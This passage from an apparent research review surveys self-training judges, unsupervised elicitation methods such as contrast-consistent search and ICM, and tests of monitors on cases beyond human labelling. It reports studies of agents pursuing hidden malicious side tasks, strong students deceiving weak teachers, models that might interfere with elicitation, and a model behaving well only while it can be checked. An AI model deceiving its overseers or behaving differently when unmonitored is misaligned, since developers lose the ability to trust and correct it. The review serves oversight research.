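The model improved in each of five rounds and came close to matching one trained on the correct labels. The teacher and the student are the same model, but the teacher reasons before giving a verdict, so its labels contain information that the student's immediate verdicts lack. Systematic errors in the teacher's reasoning would still end up in the labels.

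Relabelling clearly improved on the original model used unchanged. But Martin and Roger don't report how the loop compares with simply applying a classifier trained on cyber conversations to the new cases, which is the baseline it would have to beat. They also didn't start the loop from such a classifier, although this seems an obvious combination to try.

The experiment also depended on correct labels to choose the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Performance was very sensitive to this rate, and the researchers chose the one that worked best on labelled ControlArena test cases. Five rounds are too few to rule out a later collapse like those in training on majority answers.

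People could label Martin and Roger's test cases. The harmful agents had been given a hidden side task, so the people who set up the tests knew what to look for. For the reasoning records, the researchers removed every case in which Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't find the side task even when told what it was. This makes sense, since such a record may contain no evidence, but it also removes cases that a much better monitor might have caught.

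### Models that score their own answers

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used a model's verdicts to improve its answers, whereas the model in the loop above learned from the verdicts themselves. The model's judging improved as well. The model writes four answers to a new request and scores each out of 5, averaging three attempts. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the higher-scoring one. The improved model then writes and scores the next batch.

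No person compares these answers, but the researchers first trained the model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, on 3,200 human-written answers. They also trained it to judge answers using 1,630 examples, for which they kept only machine-written evaluations that agreed with human rankings.

| Training | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|
| Human-written answers only | 65.1% |
| Plus judging examples based on human rankings | 78.7% |
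| Plus one round of self-scored pairs | 80.4% |
| Plus a second round | 81.7% |

Self-training thus improved on the unchanged seed model by only 3 points, compared with almost 14 from the human rankings. The self-scored pairs contained no examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model became a better judge because it became better at following instructions in general. The wording of the scoring prompt mattered more than the training. With a different prompt, agreement before any training on judging was 26.6% instead of 65.1%.

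The test used human rankings of ordinary requests, so it didn't go beyond what people can judge. The model improved little at mathematics and logical reasoning, and its answers more than doubled in length over the two rounds. Judges often prefer longer answers, so length may account for part of the apparent improvement. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to make the method work for mathematics by having the model judge individual steps.

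A judge that stays the same while the solver improves can become a weak point. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a later method called Meta-Rewarding, which also trains the judge. The model rates its own evaluations, and these ratings become training data for judging, but they add no evidence from outside the model. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that solvers and judges trained together can adapt to each other while performance on independent criteria stops improving or gets worse.

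### Pairs with a known winner

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, construct pairs in which one answer should be worse, to avoid relying on the judge's own verdicts. A model first answers a user's request. It then writes a similar but different request and answers that one as well as it can. The second answer may be well written, but it is labelled as the worse one because it answers the wrong request.

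The judge compares the two answers up to 15 times, explaining its reasoning each time. The researchers keep one explanation that leads to the expected verdict and drop the pair if none does. They then train the original model on these explanations and use the result as the judge in the next round. As the judge improves, it gets more of the difficult pairs right, so more of them enter the training data.

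Five rounds of relabelling and training raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's score on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, from 75.4 to 88.3. The first round alone raised it to 83.9. Training on human preferences in the same way gave 87.0 at best, although a different kind of judge trained on the same human data scored 88.8. Relabelling therefore worked about as well as human labels.

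The gains were uneven. The score on difficult chat questions rose from 58.9 to 84.2, but the reasoning score rose only from 78.5 to 81.0. On another test, agreement with people rose from 77.8% to 78.9%. Wang and colleagues found that training pairs generally helped most with the skills they resembled, so pairs built around misread requests may mainly teach a judge to notice when an answer misses the question.

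People still wrote the 20,582 requests, and the original model had learned human preferences in earlier training. People could also judge the test cases. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) builds pairs in the same way and trains the judge to write an evaluation plan before carrying it out.

Constructed pairs have an advantage over self-scored ones because the expected verdict comes from how the pair was made, so a judge's confident mistake doesn't become a label. In mathematics, developers could take a proof known to be sound and plant an error in it, or pair it with a slightly different theorem that it doesn't prove. They would then know the label even if the error or mismatch were very hard to find.

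Planting errors in proofs to train a checker would require sound proofs at the level the checker is meant to reach, and the planted errors may not resemble the ones models make. Wang and colleagues also tried asking a model for a bad answer, and the resulting judge scored 80.7, compared with 83.8 for their other method. A checker trained on proofs paired with the wrong theorems might learn to compare the theorem's statement with the proof's conclusion and still miss a false step in between.

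## Consistency as a substitute for trusted labels

Planting errors requires sound proofs, and plain transfer requires a source domain that resembles the target. Developers who have neither can still search for the most consistent set of labels for the new cases, because correct verdicts don't contradict each other and should follow a pattern that a pretrained model recognises. Researchers call this unsupervised elicitation, which means using what a model learned in pretraining to get accurate judgements without external labels.

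### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used little more than the rule that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a question. Their method, contrast-consistent search, writes out each question once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and records the model's internal state for each version. It subtracts the average state of each group, to remove the difference between the two words themselves. A linear classifier then turns the two states into probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ that "Yes" and "No" are correct. Its loss on each question is

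[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term of the loss is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second rewards confidence, since the classifier could otherwise answer 50% to everything. Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the method was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a classifier trained on correct labels. The loss doesn't determine which of the two groups is the "yes" group, so the researchers reported whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

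The loss also has many solutions unrelated to truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a classifier can reach a loss of zero by dividing the questions into any two groups. If *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 for every question in one group, and the reverse in the other, both terms are zero. In one experiment, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and in many runs the classifier sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word.

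### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, narrow down the solutions by requiring each label to be predictable from all the others. To measure this mutual predictability, they show a pretrained model every other case with its label and record the log probability it gives to the label of the remaining case. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), looks for the labelling with the highest value of

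α × (sum of the log probabilities) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets how much predictability counts. Two labels contradict each other if, for example, they mark different answers to the same problem as correct.

A thousand cases with two possible labels have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings, so the method can't try them all. It searches as follows.

1. Give a few cases, typically eight, random labels and resolve any contradictions.
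2. Pick another case, or return to one that already has a label. Unlabelled cases with a logical connection to labelled ones get priority.
3. Give it the label the model considers most likely in view of all the other labels.
4. If this contradicts another label, compare the consistent ways of labelling the two cases and choose the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if the total score has risen. If it has fallen by *d*, keep the change with probability e^(−*d*/*T*), where *T* shrinks as the search goes on.

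The last step lets the search escape a mediocre labelling early on, when *T* is still large. Returning to labelled cases lets it correct earlier mistakes. In a test on questions about common misconceptions, final accuracy fell only moderately even when all eight starting labels were wrong.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
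3. Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

Statements 1 and 2 can't both be true, and neither can 3 and 4. Suppose the model gives each label the following probability when it sees the other three. These numbers are made up.

| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label | Sum of log probabilities | Contradictions |
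|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.20 | −6.44 | 0 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 |

The third labelling is free of contradictions but follows no pattern, so it scores badly. The last is the most predictable, because anyone who sees three "trues" will expect a fourth. With α = 1, its two contradictions reduce its score to −2.21, and the first labelling scores higher. But Wen and colleagues usually start with α = 50, which would put the last labelling ahead, −12 to −21, so the search has to resolve contradictions directly instead of relying on the penalty. The second labelling is the exact reverse of the first and equally consistent. It scores lower than the first only because the model has learned what "harmless" means.

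When cases are long, the labelled examples don't all fit into one prompt, so a scalable version trains the model on them instead. The model first labels every case, and a program resolves each contradiction in favour of the most confident label. The program then divides the cases into groups, called folds, and keeps logically connected cases together. For each fold, a copy of the model trains on the labels from all the other folds and relabels the cases in that one. The program resolves any new contradictions, the main model trains on the combined labels, and the next round starts from there. This is very close to ordinary self-training, except that it starts without any trusted labels.

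### Results against human labels

In the main tests, pretrained Llama 3 models had to judge solutions to grade-school word problems and answers to questions about common misconceptions (the TruthfulQA dataset), and choose the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies. In a fourth test, they had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written.

| Accuracy with | Word problems | Misconceptions | Chatbot replies | Author's gender |
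|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 78.1% | 92.0% | – | 80.5% |
| Labels from individual people | – | – | 65.5% | – |
| Labels from GPT-4o | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% | 77.0% |
| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% | 79.7% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 67.0% | 63.0% | 53.0% | – |

The gender test comes closest to a task that supervisors can't do. Five people tried it and were right only 60% of the time, and the correct answers came from the bloggers' own information. For the chatbot replies, the test labels were majority votes among four people. ICM predicted the majority's view better than training on one person's label per case did, but doing so doesn't require judgement beyond human ability.

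ICM's labels also worked better as examples than correct labels with random errors added until they were equally inaccurate. In arithmetic, by contrast, a model's own mistakes did more harm than random ones. The results may differ because ICM's labels mainly have to show the model which task to do, and labels that fit the model's own understanding do this more clearly.

Wen and colleagues also used the scalable version to train a reward model from Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 pairs of replies without human labels, then used that model to train an assistant. A reward model based on the larger Claude 4 Opus rated this assistant about as highly, on average, as one trained with production-quality human labels. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

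The reward model itself did less well. It averaged 0.79 on RewardBench, lower than a model trained on the same number of human labels. On the two hardest parts of the benchmark, most of the reward models were close to chance, but the one trained from Sonnet on 5,000 human labels was right 66% of the time. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a post about an earlier experiment with the smaller Claude Haiku models, the reward model and the assistant had both outperformed their human-supervised counterparts. The stronger model evidently got more out of good human labels. Such labels remain valuable where people can supply them, though ICM with 5,000 unlabelled pairs did better than training on only 512 human labels.

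### How much simpler methods achieve

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tested which components of ICM mattered. They compared a model given no examples with the same model given many correctly labelled examples in its prompt, and measured how much of the gap each simpler method closed. Randomly labelled examples alone closed 53% to 93% of the gap, depending on the task. Such examples show the model what kind of question to expect and how to respond, though they can't teach it the right answers.

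In repeated few-shot labelling, the model first labels some cases without any examples. Eight of these labelled cases then go into each prompt for labelling a new batch, and the new labels serve as examples in longer prompts. When a program also removed contradictions after each round, this method closed 83% to 100% of the gap. Training on labels made this way closed 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap for trained models. Using only the most confident labels as examples made little further difference.

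The simple method never calculates mutual predictability for a whole labelling, although choosing each label in view of others probably increases it. The method also needs much less compute. ICM rechecks the existing labels whenever it considers a change, so the compute it needs grows with the square of the number of cases. With a 70-billion-parameter model, ICM took hours to label 256 cases, while repeated few-shot labelling took about 40 minutes for 1,000.

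Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM's results with the published code and the same settings. On the chatbot replies, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before all 256 cases had labels.

They also found that the misconceptions test is easier than it looks. Its consistency rule requires two answers to the same question to get the same label exactly when their correct labels match. If the model recognises one answer as plainly false, the rule can give it the correct labels for all the others, so ground truth leaks into a supposedly unsupervised method. In their experiments on the gender test, the model was already about 75% accurate without examples, and correct examples raised this only to about 78%, so most of its advantage over people existed before any elicitation.

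All these comparisons used around 2,000 training cases. With about 30,000, training on correct labels raised accuracy by roughly another 10 percentage points. The unsupervised methods mostly didn't improve, and some dropped to between 50% and 55% accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues explain that large amounts of training data probably teach a model something new, while elicitation can only draw on abilities the model already has.

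### Coherence as regularisation

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a labelling as the sum of its labels' log probabilities, where the model predicts each label from those before it. ICM instead predicts each label from all the others. If the model's predictions obey the rules of probability, the order of the cases doesn't matter, and coherence is the log probability of the whole labelling.

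The most coherent set of answers can differ from the set of individually most likely answers. In one of their examples, 30% of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% are split equally among four combinations of other sauces, such as mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Mustard is then more common on burgers than mayonnaise (35% to 30%), but mayonnaise on both is the most common combination, at 30% compared with 17.5% for each of the others.

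With logarithms to base 2, a labelling's coherence with its sign reversed is the number of bits needed to write the labelling down in the most efficient code based on the model's expectations. Choosing the most coherent labelling is therefore a kind of regularisation, because it favours labellings with a short description over those that list many unrelated exceptions. Suppose *N* of the cases, chosen at random, have trusted labels. For a labelling that takes *L* bits, Qiu and colleagues prove that with probability 1 − δ

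difference between accuracy on the *N* cases and on all cases ≤ √[(2*L* + 1.44 + log₂(1/δ)) / 2*N*]

With 10,000 trusted labels, there is a 95% probability that the overall accuracy of a labelling that takes 100 bits to describe is at most about 10 percentage points below its accuracy on the trusted cases. There is no such guarantee for a labelling that takes 10,000 bits.

The formula's guarantee also requires trusted labels for a random sample of the cases, which a target domain lacks. Qiu and colleagues reply that pretraining supplies the missing supervision, because a pretrained model's expectations already reflect a huge amount of data. They prove that a lower bound on accuracy in the worst cases is highest when the model's expectations are as close as possible to the process that generates the correct labels. Raising this bound doesn't necessarily raise accuracy in practice, and they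 haven't compared coherence with other kinds of regularisation. They only conjecture that coherence alone can replace trusted labels, and they support this with an informal argument.

The theory suggests that, for the method to succeed, the model's expectations have to be close to the truth in the target domain, and the unlabelled cases shouldn't greatly outnumber the relevant examples in the earlier training data. Otherwise the search may settle on a pattern that the training data barely constrain. Qiu and colleagues warn that this can easily happen when the unlabelled cases all come from a narrow field, as research proofs often would.

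Their experiments also show that revising for coherence for too long can reduce accuracy. A model with 1 billion parameters repeatedly revised its answers to 100 word problems, each time in view of its other answers. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to a peak that averaged 45.9% across runs, then fell to 35.6% by round 40. The researchers recommend stopping early, which again requires some way to measure accuracy.

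Qiu and colleagues also tested whether coherence could distinguish honest solutions from deceptive ones. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems, along with deliberately wrong ones written to be convincing. A model with 0.6 billion parameters assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored each one separately. When the researchers measured how much the solutions in a group helped to predict each other, the honest ones scored higher. This is encouraging for using weak models as judges, but GPT-5 made these errors on request. A model that misunderstands a theorem might make the same mistake in all five solutions, and those solutions could also predict each other well.

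### The most natural labelling need not be the true one

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) argues that, for models trained on a mixture of right and wrong answers, a consistent misunderstanding can be as coherent as the truth. Random errors take a lot of memory because the model has to store each one separately. Errors that follow a rule about as simple as the true one take no more memory than the truth, so saving memory doesn't favour the right answers. The account isn't fully confirmed, since it also predicts that models should filter out complicated false rules more strongly than simple ones, and they didn't.

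Qiu and colleagues answer that most coherent falsehoods conflict with something in the pretraining data, which lowers their score. They accept that this penalty may not be enough to identify the truth. It helps least where the pretraining data contain the same mistake or too little information to expose it.

A search for consistency can find someone's beliefs instead of the truth. Farquhar and colleagues added a fictional expert, Alice, to their prompts about film reviews and gave her a random opinion of each one. Contrast-consistent search and two other unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers point out that the classifiers may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched, but expect capable models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, because this helps to predict what those people write. Such beliefs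 can satisfy any consistency rule that the truth satisfies, so adding more rules may not exclude them.

The opposite failure occurs when the intended labelling isn't natural to the model. Wen and colleagues constructed pairs of poems in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in how the model judged poems favoured mentioning the sun.

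ICM will still find some pattern in questions that may have no agreed answer. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied it to moral questions because correct labels for them are hard to construct. A reader commenting on *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, a forum post about ICM, described trying the method on everyday moral dilemmas. The resulting labels separated restraint and self-care from assertiveness and duty. That is a sensible way to sort the cases, but it doesn't establish which choices are right.

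When applied to proofs, a consistency method may settle on a label such as "a typical expert would accept this" instead of "sound". The two labels agree on most proofs in the pretraining data, and expert acceptance may be easier for a model to predict. They differ on the convincing but flawed proofs that a better checker is supposed to catch. Shrivastava and colleagues likewise warn that their methods may fail where people share a consistent and prominent false belief. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that distracting features mislead these methods even when the methods are combined with labels for easy cases.

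Logical constraints would also help less with proofs than they did with word problems. Two solutions with different final answers can't both be right, so a confident label for one often determines the labels of several others. A proof of a theorem and a proof of its negation can't both be sound either, but most flawed proofs are probably failed attempts at true theorems. A flawed proof can therefore reach the same conclusion as a sound one, and constraints of this kind can't distinguish them.

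## Tests on cases built to lie beyond the supervisor

Most of the experiments so far used cases with known labels, which the researchers hid from the training method and used only to score the result. But hiding a label doesn't make an ordinary test question resemble a case that people can't label, so some researchers also add difficulties they expect in such cases.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. The researchers trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. In addition problems, for instance, the models accepted a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers then trained probes, linear classifiers that use a model's internal state, on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested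 them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a supervisor who can check a model on easy questions but not on hard ones, where its answers may no longer be truthful.

The best kind of probe had an average AUROC of about 0.79, which closed 75% of the gap between a probe trained on Bob's errors (0.53) and one trained on correct labels (0.87). Contrast-consistent search, which looks for answers that don't contradict each other, closed 54% of the gap when it used only Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it used all the questions, including Bob's. Adding unlabelled cases from the target domain made the probe worse, probably because Bob's errors formed another consistent pattern that it could find.

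### Three added difficulties

Canavan and colleagues designed their tests around three difficulties. The cases may have a feature that stands out more strongly than truth in the model's internal state. Nearly all the training cases may belong to one class, as when a monitor mostly sees harmless code. Some questions may have no answer that the model could know, and a judge should then report low confidence.

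| Difficulty | Cases | Question | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salient feature | Pairs of solutions to grade-school word problems | Which is correct? | A professor endorses one at random, or one has odd punctuation or a different tense |
| Salient feature | Political statements | Is it factually correct? | Political leaning |
| Salient feature | Comments from a news site | Is it sexually explicit? | Toxicity |
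| Unbalanced training set | Solutions to word problems | Is it correct? | Between 0% and 100% are correct |
| Unbalanced training set | Sequences of ten computer commands | Is it malicious? | 50%, 99% or 100% are safe |
| No answer | Solutions to word problems, mixed with political opinions | Is it correct? | The opinions are neither correct nor incorrect |

The judges were Llama 3.1 models, which had to answer without reasoning first. Canavan and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter model for the political opinions, both the 70-billion and 8-billion models for the commands, and the 8-billion model for everything else.

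### Combining easy labels with consistency

Each method could use unlabelled cases from the hard task, labelled cases from a much easier one, or both. The easy task was to say whether one number is larger than another. One probe learned only from the easy task's labels and classified the hard cases without further training. The unsupervised methods included contrast-consistent search and repeated few-shot labelling, which uses the model's own labels as examples for its next round of labelling. Another probe used the direction along which the difference between the model's internal states for "yes" and "no" varied most across cases, found by principal component analysis (PCA).

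Canavan and colleagues also trained a probe on both kinds of data at once. It minimises a weighted sum:

(inconsistency on unlabelled hard cases) + λ × (loss on labelled easy cases)

where λ sets how much the easy labels count. They hoped that the first term would find patterns present in the hard cases and that the second would exclude those unrelated to truth. A probe that responds only to political leaning, for example, can't tell which of two numbers is larger. But a probe that responds to both truth and political leaning can still get every number comparison right, because those statements have no political leaning. The easy labels do nothing to exclude it.

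Their other idea was to combine 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that at least one of them would track the truth. The probes were either random or based on different PCA directions. In one version, the researchers added the probes one at a time and reversed any that disagreed with the existing group on most cases. In the other, each probe's weight was proportional to

e^(10 × its AUROC on the easy cases)

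so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 counted about 20 times as much as one with 0.6.

The unsupervised probes had help that wouldn't be available in practice. Canavan and colleagues used the correct labels to decide which of a probe's two groups was the "true" one, and they chose which layer of the network to use by testing contrast-consistent search on the unmodified word problems.

### A professor's opinion and political leaning

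When the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with one of the two solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. The professor was right half the time, so the endorsement was useless as evidence. Odd punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a different tense changed it by less than 2.

The political statements had separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, the verdicts of every method except the combinations of PCA probes matched political leaning better than factual correctness. This was true even of the probe trained on number comparisons, which had seen no political statements in training. A model with 8 billion parameters may not have learned whether many of these statements are true, which would leave political leaning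 as the clearest pattern available.

On the news comments, the combinations of PCA probes failed too. Their verdicts matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better, even though the prompt was about sexual explicitness. Only repeated few-shot labelling avoided this problem, but it had failed on the political statements. Without correct labels, a developer could not have known which method to trust on which task.

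### Rare malicious commands

Contrast-consistent search did about as well on a training set in which every solution was wrong as on a balanced one, or better. It did much worse when every solution was correct. Both unbalanced sets should have caused serious problems, because the method subtracts the average internal state of the "yes" versions of the cases from each "yes" version, and does the same for the "no" versions. If every solution is wrong, every "yes" is false and every "no" is true, so the subtraction should remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between the two words. The same should happen when every solution is correct.

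The command sequences are closer to a real monitoring task. GPT-4o mini wrote them while either carrying out an assigned task honestly or trying to download and run a dummy malware file. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, the probe trained on number comparisons reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model, and no other method got above 0.75. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the same probe reached only 0.67, although contrast-consistent search had reached 0.75 with a balanced training set.

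The number-comparison probe doesn't train on the commands, so their balance can't affect it. Its result with the larger model is remarkable, since comparing numbers has almost nothing to do with detecting malware. Larger models may represent truth in a more general way, but two models are too few to establish this. A probe could also have gained some accuracy by recognising a weaker model's style, because that model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones.

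The unsupervised methods did poorly even with a balanced training set. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a post about the same experiments, Canavan and colleagues attribute this to salient features such as length.

### Questions without an answer

In the test that mixed word problems with political opinions, a good judge would give correct solutions high scores, wrong solutions low scores, and opinions scores in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

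relative confidence = ½ Var(*G*) / Var(*X*)

where *G* is the set of scores for the word problems, *X* is an equal mixture of those scores and the scores for the opinions, and Var is the variance, a measure of spread. The result is 1 if every opinion gets the average score of the word problems, and 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution.

Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the word problems, but none reached a relative confidence of 60%. If both sets of scores have the same average, 60% means the scores for opinions are 82% as spread out as those for word problems. The judges were therefore about as confident about political opinions as about arithmetic. Repeated few-shot labelling eventually marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

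A low value can also result from sorting the cases by topic. Contrast-consistent search largely separated mathematics from politics, which lowers the measure because the two sets then have different averages. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing these two topics is unrealistic. A better test would use questions of the same kind, some with answers and some without.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) points out a similar problem in two sets of questions used to test whether models recognise what can't be known. The answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources, so a probe may learn to recognise the source. In the paper's experiments, probes for unanswerable questions transferred well between sets only if the questions were unanswerable for the same reason. A proof checker that has learned to be unsure about ambiguous theorem statements may therefore still be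 overconfident about proofs it doesn't understand.

### Easy labels that distinguish truth from its rivals

Canavan and colleagues didn't test any fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods. Jeon and colleagues found failures after ordinary distribution shifts, but these don't show how weak-to-strong training would perform under these particular difficulties.

The easy labels in these tests were also extremely easy, a limitation the paper doesn't list. Adding other sets of simple statements made little difference in a preliminary experiment on the word problems. But the more favourable results on easy-to-hard generalisation came from source tasks much closer to the target, such as easier competition problems. So the failures on political statements don't show that a judge trained on easy political fact-checks would fail on difficult ones.

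Which easy cases have labels can matter as much as how many do. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and has to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the answer the model is supposed to give always matches the true bit. A probe trained only on ally cases could therefore be detecting either the true bit or the required answer, and more ally cases would not show which.

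In one model trained to play this game, a probe for the true bit trained only on cases with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on cases with rivals, which means it ranked almost every pair of cases the wrong way round. Probes trained on labelled cases with both allies and rivals scored 1.000. They had about twice as many training cases, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. The prompt also stated the secret bit, which makes it much easier to find than the answer to a hard question.

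In another model, Jayabahu compared two probes that both had perfect accuracy on new cases with allies, the source domain. On cases with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. The probes' training cases differed only in the wording of the instructions.

For a proof checker, neatness could play the same role as the expected answer in this game. If all the neat school proofs in the training set are sound and all the messy ones are flawed, a model that checks only for neatness will fit the labels as well as one that checks the proofs. Developers can add neat proofs with errors and messy proofs without them, which is easy at school level. This only rules out alternatives to soundness that somebody has thought of, and a feature that matters only in research proofs may not vary among school proofs at all.

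### Students that go wrong where the teacher is unsure

A student's errors may also cluster in cases that its teacher can't judge. *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving a student a second goal that conflicted with its teacher's labels. The teacher trained on 4,000 pairs of chatbot replies, correctly labelled to show which reply was more harmless. It then labelled another 4,000 pairs for a stronger student. In one version of the test, training pushed the student further towards the harmful reply whenever it already leaned that way. In the other, the student also trained on 4,000 pairs labelled for helpfulness.

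Yang and colleagues counted a case as known to a model if the model, when trained on correct labels, assigned the correct answer a probability of at least 75%. They then took the cases that the student got right without the conflicting goal but wrong with it. Their deception score is the share of these cases that were known to the student but unknown to the teacher. With GPT-2 and OPT models as reward models, the score ranged from about 0.2 to just over 0.5, and it rose as the gap in ability between teacher and student grew.

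Part of this rise is automatic, since a stronger student knows more cases that its teacher doesn't. But with the largest GPT-2 model as the teacher, the score rose faster than the share of such cases. Yang and colleagues conclude that stronger students are probably more prone to deceive their teachers.

A simpler explanation doesn't require the student to represent what its teacher knows. Suppose the teacher gives the harmless reply a 95% chance of being the right choice in one pair and 55% in another. Moving the student's probability from the teacher's figure to 50% adds about 100 times as much loss in the first pair as in the second. Any conflicting goal will therefore change the student's answer to the second pair first. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) likewise describes the result as students overfitting to their teachers' noisy labels.

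The effect persisted when students saw only the teacher's choice of reply, not its confidence. This also fits the simpler explanation, because the teacher's wrong choices are probably concentrated in cases it doesn't know. Yang and colleagues found similar errors without any conflicting goal, and they acknowledge that they couldn't separate deception from the effect of wrong labels there.

Whatever the cause, the errors occur where the teacher is least able to detect them. Training only on labels that were both correct and confident did not reduce the deception score, even though developers without ground truth couldn't build a filter that good. The filter removes the wrong labels, but it also removes every case the teacher is unsure about, so nothing in the remaining data counteracts the conflicting goal in those cases. When the weak teacher trained a mid-sized model that then trained Mistral-7B,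 the final student was more accurate and had a lower deception score, though the problem was far from solved.

A later study, *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the training method. The researchers used Llama models and two sets of harmlessness comparisons. They trained teachers and students by either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which gave eight combinations of methods and data. They measured the share of the student's errors in which the student gave the correct reply less than a 25% chance while the teacher gave it between 25% and 75%.

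This share ranged from 0.002 to 0.457 and was below 0.1 in six of the eight combinations. The study isn't a direct replication, because it used a different measure and had no deliberately conflicting goal. The share was highest where the student's confidence varied most from case to case. Osooli and colleagues suggest using this variation as a warning sign, but they call the evidence exploratory because there were only eight combinations. Some correlation is also to be expected, because a student whose confidence always stays near 50% can't make confident errors.

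### From single tests to a relabelling loop

Repeated few-shot labelling was the only method in Canavan and colleagues' tests that trained or prompted a model on its own earlier labels. It started without any trusted labels, and on the political opinions it settled on a rule unrelated to correctness. A loop that starts from trusted labels has an advantage only if those labels distinguish truth from the rival feature. If none of the school proofs mention a professor, for example, their labels can't stop relabelling from reinforcing a checker's slight preference for endorsed proofs.

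Passing through intermediate cases might help, since a checker that still understands most of the proofs has less reason to rely on an endorsement. None of these experiments tested that or let the judge reason before its verdict, although such reasoning greatly improved the monitors trained by Martin and Roger. Canavan and colleagues also note that a model might deliberately interfere with attempts to elicit its knowledge.

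Researchers could test the whole procedure on proofs at school, undergraduate and doctoral-exam level, adding a professor's endorsement to randomly chosen proofs at the two higher levels. They would train a checker on the school labels, then have it label the proofs at each higher level in turn and retrain it on those labels. Finally, they would compare the retrained checker with the original on the doctoral-exam proofs. This experiment is already possible because experts can still label proofs at all three levels.

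## Checking a judge when nobody can label its cases

Suppose the retrained checker does well at school, undergraduate and doctoral-exam level, and its developers now want to use it on research proofs that no expert can label. They could argue that its success wherever anyone could test it justifies trusting it one level further. They could also object that it has no track record on research proofs.

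### One more step or a leap of faith

Some plans for making AI safe depend on this choice. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which each generation of AI systems helps to establish that the next has no hidden goals. People check the first generation themselves and hand over more of the work each time. The hope is that each generation can still assess the next if the next is only slightly more capable.

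Jan Leike, a co-author of Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments, writes in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that developers take a "leap of faith on generalization" for the cases they cannot check, even if they have plenty of evidence from other tasks and can check a few cases at great expense. He adds that a model more capable than its supervisors would probably know when they could no longer check it. A model that had behaved well only because they could check it would then stop behaving well.

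Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that the plan can fail even if no model is deceiving anyone, because systematic errors could go unnoticed. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers catch. Models also make different mistakes from people, and may eventually use arguments that no reviewer can follow. In most sciences, later results expose such errors. But if an AI system is wrongly judged safe, developers may find out only after it has done harm.

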